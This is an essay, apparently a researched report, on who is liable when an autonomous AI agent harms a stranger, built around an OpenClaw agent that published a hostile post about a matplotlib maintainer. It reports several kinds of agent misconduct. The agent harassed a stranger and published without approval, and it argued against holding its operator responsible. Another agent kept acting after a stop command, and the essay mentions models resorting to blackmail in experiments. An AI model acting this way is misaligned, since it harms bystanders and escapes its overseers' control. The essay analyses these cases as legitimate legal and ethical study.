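In a California civil suit, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh.

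The word "used" covers an OpenClaw operator, so in a California suit MJ Rathbun's operator could not avoid liability just by saying that the agent did it. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section does not create a new claim, and the defendant can still raise other defences, such as presenting evidence about causation and foreseeability or arguing that someone else shares the fault.

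A bar on pleading the agent's autonomy may be narrower in practice than it looks. The operator can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, using largely the same evidence. Much therefore depends on how specifically courts define the harm that the operator had to foresee. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that they should consider the general type of harm, since it is foreseeable that AI systems will sometimes fail to act as intended, even when a particular failure is not. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but objects that it doesn't determine how to divide fault among several parties. Lior's approach is reasonable for an agent that publishes without review, but it would be less fair to an operator who had approved every post and whose agent then broke into a stranger's computer.

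A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a version of the autonomy defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares, and it gave him wrong information about bereavement discounts. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "remarkable". It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*.

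Lawyers often cite the Moffatt decision, but it carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on information from a company's own website, while Shambaugh had no dealings with the operator and did not rely on anything the agent wrote. The decision is useful against an operator who says the agent is a separate being, but it doesn't establish what an operator owes a stranger.

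### Court rulings in 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an operator must compensate a stranger whom an autonomous agent defamed or harassed. Two American rulings are similar enough to be useful.

In *Capconvert v. Brown*, Benjamin Brown's former employer accused him of taking trade secrets and obtained a temporary order barring him from using AI agents developed, trained or prompted with the employer's information. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that Brown told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but the agent kept using the data. On 28 July, a federal magistrate judge in California wrote that the distinction between Brown's own actions and his agent's "rings hollow" and found that he had violated the order.

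Brown's duty came from a court order that expressly covered bots, so the ruling does not show that operators owe a similar duty to everyone. But it suggests that a judge will expect an operator to check that a stop command has worked.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that on 4 August the court held that the user, not the company behind the assistant, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the federal anti-hacking statute concerns access by a person, however advanced the tool. This supports treating an agent's acts as those of whoever directs it. But the users in that case had asked for particular goods, while MJ Rathbun chose its own projects and target. The court also did not decide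 tort claims, which include negligence and defamation.

### The "Acting with AI" framework

Yao's framework covers the gap that these rulings leave, and it uses the matplotlib incident as one of its four examples, under the name "Case D". It classifies each harmful step by its relation to the plan that a human had approved. A court would look at the agent's records and ask four questions:

- Had a human set an overall goal?
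- Does an ordinary chain of means and ends connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's capabilities and permissions?
- Did the step carry a high risk, for instance by affecting an outsider, without anyone confirming it?

If the agent used an unauthorised means to reach the user's goal, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies the result but not the method is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent substituted its own goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so large that the employer is no longer liable. The employer remains liable for a smaller departure, called a "detour". The contractor and frolic comparisons both shift liability from the user towards the developer or, for a contractor, sometimes the deployer.

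In Case D, Yao finds that the operator gave the agent a lawful goal and let it choose the methods. The agent went beyond the operator's specific instructions when it wrote the attack. It then published the attack, which had legal consequences, without anyone confirming that step. Yao would judge the operator by how much freedom they knew they were giving the agent and how they responded to signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on a developer or deployer whose system let an agent publish such posts without permissions or review.

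Yao's own questions suggest that the drift was smaller than this. Blogging about GitHub was part of the agent's job, and the agent linked to the attack from the closed request, apparently to get its code accepted. The attack therefore looks like an unauthorised means to the operator's goal, although the line in the agent's log about building a case for AI contributors' rights doesn't fit that reading. Most of the case would then depend on the contractor comparison, which has two weaknesses here. It is fair for a client to escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue MJ Rathbun. The operator also controlled the most important part of the method by telling the agent not to ask.

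It is also unclear who counts as the deployer. A company that sells a finished assistant decides what the assistant can do, but an OpenClaw operator makes many of those decisions by choosing the models, accounts, permissions and schedule. If courts applying the framework counted such an operator as a deployer, MJ Rathbun's operator would bear more responsibility than the contractor comparison suggests.

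Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a developer or deployer that controlled the records and failed to keep them. MJ Rathbun's operator announced the permanent deletion of the virtual machine. Under Yao's rule, the lack of evidence that now protects the operator could count against them. The framework is a proposal within American law, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions.

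### Can an operator correct an agent?

While the operator was still silent, the agent published a comment, which Shambaugh reproduces, arguing against holding operators responsible. It wrote that operators shouldn't be compared with employers, because a boss can warn, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little "beyond adding a system prompt note".

The argument is partly right. A warning doesn't frighten a language model, and a line in its instructions may not change its behaviour reliably. But in other respects an operator has more power over an agent than any employer has over an employee. The operator can rewrite the agent's personality file, take away its accounts, make it wait for approval or shut it down. Yao notes that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex already have settings that require a person's approval for certain actions. One commenter on Shambaugh's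 fourth post, who was promoting his own agent framework, pointed out that with an approval step the attack would have stayed in a queue as a draft. If correcting an agent afterwards works badly, the operator has a reason to set limits beforehand.

The agent also claimed that a boss who objects only after the misconduct "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". This reverses the usual judgement, since warning in advance is more careful.

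### Hobbyists and ruinous claims

A more serious objection is that holding operators liable for everything their agents do would be unfair to hobbyists. Anyone can install OpenClaw in an evening, and a single agent can deal with hundreds of strangers while its operator sleeps. A person with no bad intentions could lose their savings over an experiment, and careful people may stop experimenting while reckless people carry on.

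This is a good argument against strict liability. It is weaker against negligence, because operators can protect themselves with precautions that often cost little. Compensation also depends on the loss. Moffatt received less than $1,000, and an agent that insults a maintainer will usually do less damage than one that empties a company's database. Legal fees are a real problem, however, because even a hobbyist who wins a defamation case may be unable to pay them.

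Insurance could make the risk manageable. Yao cites a product for small businesses that the insurer HSB announced in March 2026, but the Casualty Actuarial Society reports that insurers have not yet settled how to price the risk from agents. An uninsured hobbyist may be unable to pay a judgment, so the victim of a serious attack could win in court and receive no money. For such cases, Yao thinks strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would serve victims better than a more precise finding of fault.

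## The case that developers, framework authors and hosts share responsibility

A victim who cannot find the operator, or finds one who has no money, may look for someone else to hold responsible. MJ Rathbun used models from several developers, ran on OpenClaw, and published its attack through GitHub. The people behind these tools are easier to find than an anonymous operator, and they controlled things the operator did not.

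### The model developer

The developer arguably shares responsibility because it trains the model. An operator can add a line to a personality file, but only the developer can change how the model responds to refusals in every framework that uses it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for harassment and close accounts. Shambaugh thought that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write an attack like the one on him and that the OpenClaw agent lacked their guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

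That comparison is weak, because OpenClaw has no language model of its own and can run on Claude. Any safety training the agent had came from whichever model the operator connected. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for an attack, so there was no request to refuse. The model would have had to detect during a coding job that its own next step was harassment.

The developer's best defence is that the operator rotated models, so no single company could follow the agent's behaviour over several weeks. That is a weaker excuse for missing the attack itself. Unless the operator switched models partway through, one model probably processed the refusal, the research on Shambaugh and the finished post. If that model ran on its developer's servers, the developer could in principle have caught the attack.

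Developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 have a stronger argument against sharing responsibility. They publish the model's files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot monitor those copies, close their users' accounts or recall them after discovering a fault. Users can also undo much of the safety training with a modest amount of further training. Such a developer can fairly be held responsible for its testing before release, but it has little control afterwards.

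Stricter refusals would also make models less useful. The attack on Shambaugh resembled ordinary criticism of a public decision, and a model that refused to criticise named people would be of little use to a journalist or a dissatisfied customer. A narrower rule could require human approval before an agent publishes guesses about a private individual's motives. That would have covered the attack without restricting most criticism.

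### *Walters v. OpenAI* and later rulings

Courts have mostly considered AI companies' liability for defamation in cases about chatbots and search summaries. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit when ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl admitted he had not believed it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

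A Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, partly because Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors. She also found no negligence. An OpenAI expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such mistakes, according to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*. The negligence finding is generous to OpenAI, because the most careful company in an industry may still be careless, as Learned Hand pointed out in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios.

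Two American rulings in 2026 let claims against Google continue. Robby Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that its disclaimers meant readers could not reasonably rely on the output. The judge replied that she could not yet tell who had seen which disclaimer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026).

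The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck, because in Delaware a claim survives this early stage if success is conceivable. Google also assumed, for its motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on that point (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Part of Starbuck's evidence that other people saw the statements is an AI-generated statement that the AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that could itself be a hallucination.

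The other ruling concerns Jimmy Keene, a former FBI informant. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, allegedly stated that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. On 14 September, a federal judge in Illinois let most of his claim proceed. The judge reasoned that someone who searches for a person's name wants facts, whereas Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce work for him. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) adds that the overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

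Neither court has found Google liable. A Munich court went further and ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers, though only through a temporary injunction. Reason reports that the court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources themselves.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only nine such claims in American courts by June. Starbuck had also sued Meta, but settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, seeks more than $100 million from Google over a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. According to Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts afterwards, which would be much better evidence of financial loss than most claimants have.

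In all these cases, the company itself displayed the words to readers. The developer of the model behind MJ Rathbun's post only returned text to the operator's software, which published it, so the developer could argue that it published nothing. But it could rely less easily on the warnings that helped OpenAI, because readers of the agent's blog never saw them. Keene and Starbuck also say they repeatedly told Google about the errors, while Shambaugh did not know which developer to contact.

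### Defective design

A claimant could also sue under product liability law, which does not require showing that the developer published anything. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge allowed most claims against a chatbot company to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

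The kind of harm would be a bigger obstacle for Shambaugh. Strict product liability in the United States mainly compensates people for physical injury and property damage. It generally does not cover harm to reputation alone, so a stranger whose computer an agent wiped would have a better claim.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for judging an agent's design. Before any high-risk action, including one that affects an outsider, the agent would have to describe its plan and get confirmation. During long runs, it would also have to check that it was still pursuing the user's goals. Yao argues that a single permission prompt during setup is a weak safeguard for an agent that then acts for weeks. An operator who knowingly chose an autonomous mode would bear more of the blame, but a general permission to send replies would not excuse a design that let the agent invent defamatory facts.

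The framework carries out the agent's actions, so it is the natural place to hold a post until a person approves it. The model developer often cannot install this check.

### OpenClaw's default template

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens by telling the agent that it is "becoming someone" and ends with "This file is yours to evolve." OpenClaw's authors chose to let the agent change its own personality and asked it to inform the user when it does. They could have let it suggest changes and left the decision to the operator. They evidently expect the file to affect behaviour, since OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* describes it as having "real weight".

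Both lines were in the template when the attack happened and were still there in late November 2026. The wording about public actions has varied more. A version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* online in July included the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The November version instead requires the agent to check before taking public actions "nobody asked for". OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a companion file of working rules, likewise lets an agent post freely when the user has asked it to.

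The July wording is probably the older of the two. If so, the change would have made an attack like this one easier. MJ Rathbun's operator had asked the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so under the newer rule it could treat the attack as requested work. The July rule would at least have given it reason to stop and ask about a hostile post.

OpenClaw's authors can reply that MJ Rathbun's file contained no such rule. If the February template included one, either the operator or the agent removed it. That would give OpenClaw's authors a good defence, like a manufacturer's when someone takes the guard off its machine.

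But OpenClaw's documentation encourages operators to loosen the file. It offers a prompt they can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The prompt includes the instruction "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", which could easily cover a rule about asking permission. It also calls for strong opinions, one-sentence answers and occasional swearing. Several of its phrases appear almost word for word in MJ Rathbun's file, although "Don't stand down" is not among the changes it requests. The match suggests that OpenClaw's authors or community supplied much of the agent's tone, but it does not prove that the operator used this prompt, which may have been added to the documentation after the attack.

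All these cautions are only text, which is the deeper design problem. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog compared such a safeguard to "a suggestion box". An approval step in the framework's code would still work after somebody rewrote the personality file, as long as the agent could not change that code too.

American law gives OpenClaw's authors some protection, because strict product liability generally applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products. A non-profit foundation develops OpenClaw and gives it away, with OpenAI and GitHub among its sponsors, according to a copy of OpenClaw's introduction to the project. A claimant could still allege negligence, but would have to account for the operator's changes and choices. Sponsorship alone would be a weak reason to blame OpenAI or GitHub, since funding a project does not mean controlling its defaults.

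### GitHub and Section 230

GitHub hosted the agent's blog and the comment that linked to the attack. The practical argument for holding it responsible is that a host can remove a post even when nobody can find the author. The best reply is that GitHub did not write the post and cannot investigate every dispute between its users. If hosts had to pay whenever they wrongly left something online, they would have a strong incentive to delete accurate criticism too. Shambaugh himself wanted GitHub to preserve the record.

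American law mostly favours the host. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Since *Zeran v. AOL* in 1997, courts have generally applied the protection even when the host left the material online after a victim complained.

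The same definition works against model developers. Volokh relies on it in Reason to argue that a company whose program invents an accusation has helped to create it. The argument is persuasive, but American courts have not settled the question. OpenClaw's authors are in a better position because they supplied a general tool and a personality template, but none of the statements about Shambaugh.

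Section 230 protects GitHub only if another "person or entity" provided the post, and an autonomous AI agent is probably neither. GitHub would argue that the operator or the model developer was at least partly responsible for the post. A court would probably agree, since Congress can hardly have intended hosts to lose their protection whenever a user publishes with the help of software.

A host may lose that protection by adding AI of its own. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over tools that platforms give to advertisers, which the court let continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* similarly distinguishes delivering users' posts from transforming them. GitHub only stored and displayed MJ Rathbun's finished post. A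 search engine whose AI repeated the accusations in its own words would be much closer to Google's position in Keene's case.

Hosts can also face expensive litigation over claims they eventually defeat. On 10 August, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid being sued (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). A platform may therefore have to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal on Section 230 grounds.

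European hosts have less protection after a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its exemption from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act promptly.

### The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under their own name, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

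Under the EU AI Act, a company that releases a general-purpose model is a provider and has to document the model. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenClaw's foundation might be the provider of an AI system, but the Act exempts many free and open-source systems unless they fall under its rules on high-risk uses, prohibited practices or transparency. A hobbyist operator may not count as a deployer.

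Manita and Amari (2026) argue in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that these roles cannot resolve a case in which the deployer is an autonomous agent with no legal standing. The Act avoids that problem because only a person or organisation can be a deployer. The more serious gaps are its exception for personal use and the difficulty of applying any rule to an operator nobody can identify. The Act relies on supervision and fines, and gives victims no general right to compensation. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

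The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which could matter for an agent that edits its own personality.

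A claim like Shambaugh's would probably fail because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and generally treats distribution by non-profits as non-commercial. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid assistant could still be liable for a defect in the code, even though the volunteers who wrote it would not be.

The other limit is the list of harms, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Damage to reputation is not on the list. A person who developed a diagnosed psychological illness after an agent's long campaign might have a claim, but someone who lost only standing or work would have to rely on national defamation law or another cause of action.

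### Whether sharing responsibility improves deterrence

The best argument for shared responsibility is that careless operators can avoid paying for the harm their agents cause. Suppose each attack causes $5,000 of harm, and victims can identify and collect from only one operator in 20. An operator then expects to pay $250 per attack, and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one.

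Suppose OpenClaw's authors could prevent all 100 attacks by spending $60,000 on an approval step. This would avoid $500,000 of harm to society, but authors who face no liability would save nothing. If they had to pay 30% of the damage, they would owe $150,000 a year without the approval step, so they would have a good reason to build it.

The same example shows how shared responsibility can fail. If ten contributors each had to pay a tenth of the damage, each would owe $50,000, which is less than the approval step costs. All ten might pay the claims rather than add the step. Even with three contributors, each might wait for another to add it.

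Negligence law can avoid this problem by judging each party on the precaution it failed to take. The framework's authors would answer for the missing approval step, the developer for inadequate training or monitoring, and the operator for leaving the agent unsupervised. None could avoid liability by blaming the others. The law can also let the victim recover the full loss from any liable party, as the Product Liability Directive does when several businesses are liable for the same damage. But this can leave a solvent company paying for the fault of an operator who has disappeared.

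There is little direct evidence about which approach works. AEI (2025) argues that the ruling in *Walters* encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors. But warnings are easy to add and do not protect someone whom an agent attacks in front of strangers. Complaints alone may not be enough either. Starbuck first alerted Google in December 2023 and alleges that its AI was still inventing crimes in October 2025. If so, the cause could be a weak incentive to fix the problem or the difficulty of removing hallucinations.

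Companies sometimes act without a court order. Anthropic changed its training after its models resorted to blackmail in experiments, well before any comparable lawsuit. Concern for its reputation may have been enough to prompt the change, but an anonymous operator has no such concern.

Liability could also push some people towards less careful tools. An operator who disliked OpenClaw's approval step could remove it from a copy of the code and use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Liability would therefore have less effect on people who want to harass someone. But MJ Rathbun's operator, by their own account, was inattentive and had no plan to attack anyone. If an approval step had been on by default, that operator could have read the post about Shambaugh before it was published.

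## The case that nobody can fairly be blamed

A legislature can make someone pay for an agent's harm without deciding that anyone deserves blame for it. Some philosophers think payment may be all that victims can fairly ask for when a machine learns and acts by itself, because nobody has enough control over it to deserve blame. They call this a responsibility gap. If MJ Rathbun's attack fell into such a gap, the operator or the developers of the model or of OpenClaw might still owe Shambaugh compensation, but none of them would have wronged him.

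### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who follows the manual controls the result and is responsible for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do, because its behaviour depends on what it encounters in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the business a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works, and its maker could not have predicted this one.

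Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. A learning machine can do things that its developers and operators could neither foresee nor control.
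3. So none of those people deserve blame for such things.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So nobody deserves blame for them.

Sparrow defends the fourth step by arguing that a robot can be punished only if it suffers in a way that other people could take seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, and this might satisfy a victim's wish for revenge, but without such suffering it wouldn't be punishment. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to be responsible for what they do.

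Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without learning machines, so we have to address the responsibility gap in law and morality. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. No comparable principle applies to blog posts, so even if his argument applied to coding agents, it would not rule them out.

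The second premise is only partly true of MJ Rathbun. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge nobody can read directly, with older programs that store knowledge as written rules people can inspect and correct. An OpenClaw agent has features of both. Its language model is a neural network, but it does not learn from the agent's work. Only the agent's text files change, and the operator can read those. An operator who read the line "Don't stand down" could not have known from it what the agent would publish, but would have had a warning.

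Sparrow also accepts that an officer remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, like artillery that sometimes lands off target. He thinks this changes when a weapon chooses targets for its own reasons, based on something like beliefs and values that it can revise. MJ Rathbun chose its target, but it is doubtful that it had reasons in this sense. If it didn't, the artillery comparison fits better and the operator is still responsible.

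### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates compensation from punishment. Strict liability or a social insurance fund can ensure that a victim is compensated, but punishment is harder to arrange because it requires someone who deserves it. Danaher cites experiments in which people chose punishments mainly by how blameworthy the offender was, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, more people will want someone punished, but often no robot, programmer or manufacturer will deserve it. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

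For Danaher, a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so MJ Rathbun's operator could owe Shambaugh compensation for carelessness without deserving the punishment that angry readers might want. Leaving the agent running after the complaints arrived, however, is closer to recklessness.

Danaher worries that people who find no suitable target for blame will blame an unsuitable one, or lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. In studies he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and held robots less responsible when they looked less human. A company might therefore make its products more humanlike so that customers blame the product instead of the company. OpenClaw's template describes each agent as "becoming someone", but there is no evidence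 that this wording was meant to deflect blame.

A retribution gap may not be an injustice. Danaher himself points out that a strict believer in retribution would see nothing wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the retributive intuitions behind the worry. If they are unreliable, we are left with the real but separate problem of how to deal with public anger.

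### A careless operator and a careful one

Whether anyone can fairly be blamed depends heavily on what the operator did, so it helps to compare two versions of the matplotlib case. In the first, the operator's statement is true, and the operator was careless. They told the agent to respond without asking, paid little attention to its personality file, and left it running after people complained.

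In an invented version of the case, a careful operator writes a bland personality file that tells the agent to accept refusals, rehearses the job on dummy projects, and approves every blog post before it appears. The agent then posts its attack as a comment on the pull request. It could comment there without approval because the job required it, and its comments had caused no trouble in rehearsal. The operator deletes the comment that evening and apologises to the maintainer by name.

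Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual debate runs several problems together. They distinguish:

- **A culpability gap**, where nobody deserves blame because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm.
- **A moral accountability gap**, where people cannot explain their actions to one another, like a doctor who cannot say why a program produced a diagnosis.
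- **A public accountability gap**, where citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision.
- **An active responsibility gap**, where the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

There is no culpability gap in the case of the careless operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a properly trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be blamed for the resulting deaths, and the same reasoning applies to someone who knowingly lets an unpredictable agent write about strangers. But there is a large gap in active responsibility, since the operator apparently didn't see protecting strangers as part of running the agent. The careful operator did accept that duty and probably doesn't deserve blame. Neither operator can explain why the model wrote what it did, so there is a gap in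 moral accountability in both cases. Public accountability matters more for AISI, a government body, than for a hobbyist.

These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. A tool that explained the model's output would help the careful operator answer the maintainer's questions, but it would have done little for the careless operator, who wasn't reading the output.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument. If the harm traces back to a person, that person is responsible. If it doesn't, and the machine cannot fittingly be blamed either, then demanding that somebody take the blame is unjustified. A careless operator is therefore responsible for the harm, but if the operator was careful, the victim has suffered a misfortune for which nobody is to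 blame.

Tigard and Matthias would both say that nobody is to blame in the careful operator's case, but they disagree about whether this leaves a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much robust intuitions require. By that definition, whether there is a gap depends on whether people would still want to blame the careful operator after hearing about the rehearsals and approvals. Many probably wouldn't, which favours Tigard.

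*Find the Gap* also points out that humans often act without full knowledge or control, and hold one another responsible anyway. It defends the practice partly because being held responsible helps people become more responsible. Blaming the careless operator could make both that operator and others more responsible. The careful operator has less to learn, but it would still be reasonable to ask them to explain what happened and put it right.

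*Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that Tigard's remedies don't address developers enough. Debugging a neural network after it fails does not stop a company from releasing an unsafe one. Even if a careful operator is blameless because they could not have foreseen the harm, the developer might not be. It could have known from its own tests that the model sometimes acted against people who refused it.

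### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that the relevant choice is the earlier decision to use the machine. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, published this argument about autonomous weapons. It holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible if they deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable, and this leads to unjust harm. Himmelreich (2019) similarly disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm.

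This reply works well against the careless operator, but it is too strict if it also condemns the careful one, because everyone who runs a language model knows that its output is somewhat unpredictable. The weapons argument concerns possible massive loss of life, and even a small risk of that can be unreasonable to take. The risk of an insulting comment is less serious, particularly when the operator has taken precautions and can delete the comment. Deploying an unpredictable agent is blameworthy when the risk is too high for the benefit, or when the operator skips precautions that would have reduced the risk.

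Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that someone voluntarily accept what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough military or political standing would agree beforehand to answer for everything an autonomous weapon did, including things that person did not otherwise cause.

A coding agent's operator could do something similar by putting their name on the agent's profile with a promise to answer for its conduct. Anyone the careful operator's agent harmed would then know whom to ask for an apology, a correction or money. Agreeing to take the blame would not make the careful operator deserve it. MJ Rathbun's operator made no such promise and stayed anonymous, and the people whose agents most need someone to answer for them are the least likely to volunteer.

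### Gaps in blame and gaps in knowledge

Sometimes somebody is to blame but nobody can find out who. This is a gap in knowledge, and more facts would close it. There is a gap in blame when investigators have all the facts, including the operator's name and every message to the agent, and still find that nobody acted wrongly. Sparrow likewise distinguishes deaths for which it is very hard to determine who is responsible from deaths for which nobody could justly be held responsible.

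Nobody has publicly identified the operator in the matplotlib incident, and it is uncertain what that person told the agent to do. Those facts would settle how much blame the operator deserves, but the operator deserves some on every likely account, because even one who did not order the attack was careless in supervising the agent.

Part of what happened might still be nobody's fault, if neither the operator nor the model's developer had reason to expect this kind of attack. But a person can be to blame for taking a careless risk even if the harm takes a surprising form.

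In the UK government test, by contrast, outsiders could learn what went wrong because AISI came forward and had kept its records, which revealed several human mistakes. Without those records, outsiders could easily have wrongly concluded that nobody was at fault. If there was any harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed, it was only the harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

### Unaccountability in the OpenClaw case

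*No One to Blame*, the August 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that accountability is impossible under some arrangements of people, software and institutions, however hard anyone tries. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

They built their framework from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which had been collected for a broader project. From these they derived 20 conditions in nine categories. Some are structural, such as a supply chain in which each party can blame another. Others are technological, such as a model whose output nobody can explain, or normative, such as companies putting profit before accountability. They also found eight links by which one category reinforces another. For example, when many organisations contribute to a system, the cause of a failure is harder to trace, and each organisation can more easily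 blame the others.

Nguyen and colleagues turned each of the 20 conditions into a question and answered it for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17. The three they did not detect were people deferring too readily to the AI, public claims that the system was too complex to govern, and pressure to put profit first.

The count depends a good deal on judgement. They describe no check in which a second person answered the questions separately, and several answers could reasonably go the other way:

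- **Whether people could tell the agent from a human.** Nguyen and colleagues answer no, because it used a human-sounding identity. But its website said it was an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh cited this when he closed the pull request.
- **Whether the person formally responsible could intervene.** They answer no, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. That is true of its authors, but the operator could stop this agent and eventually did.
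- **Whether anyone argued that the system was beyond control.** They found no evidence of this. But the agent itself published a comment claiming that operators can do little to correct an agent, which another researcher might have counted.

Other answers have little to do with OpenClaw itself. No current AI agent is a legal person, a natural person or a being that can experience punishment, and nobody can fully explain a large language model's output. Those four conditions would be present even if an agent's operator published their name and address. The 17 conditions present, out of 20, are difficulties of very different sizes, so it would be a mistake to treat the count as a score of 85%. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one case, and that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the count.

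Nguyen and colleagues also intend "however hard anyone tries" narrowly, to mean that effort will fail while the arrangement stays the same. They think existing measures could fix some of the conditions, but most would need new rules or incentives. Only a few, such as software's inability to experience punishment, cannot be fixed at all.

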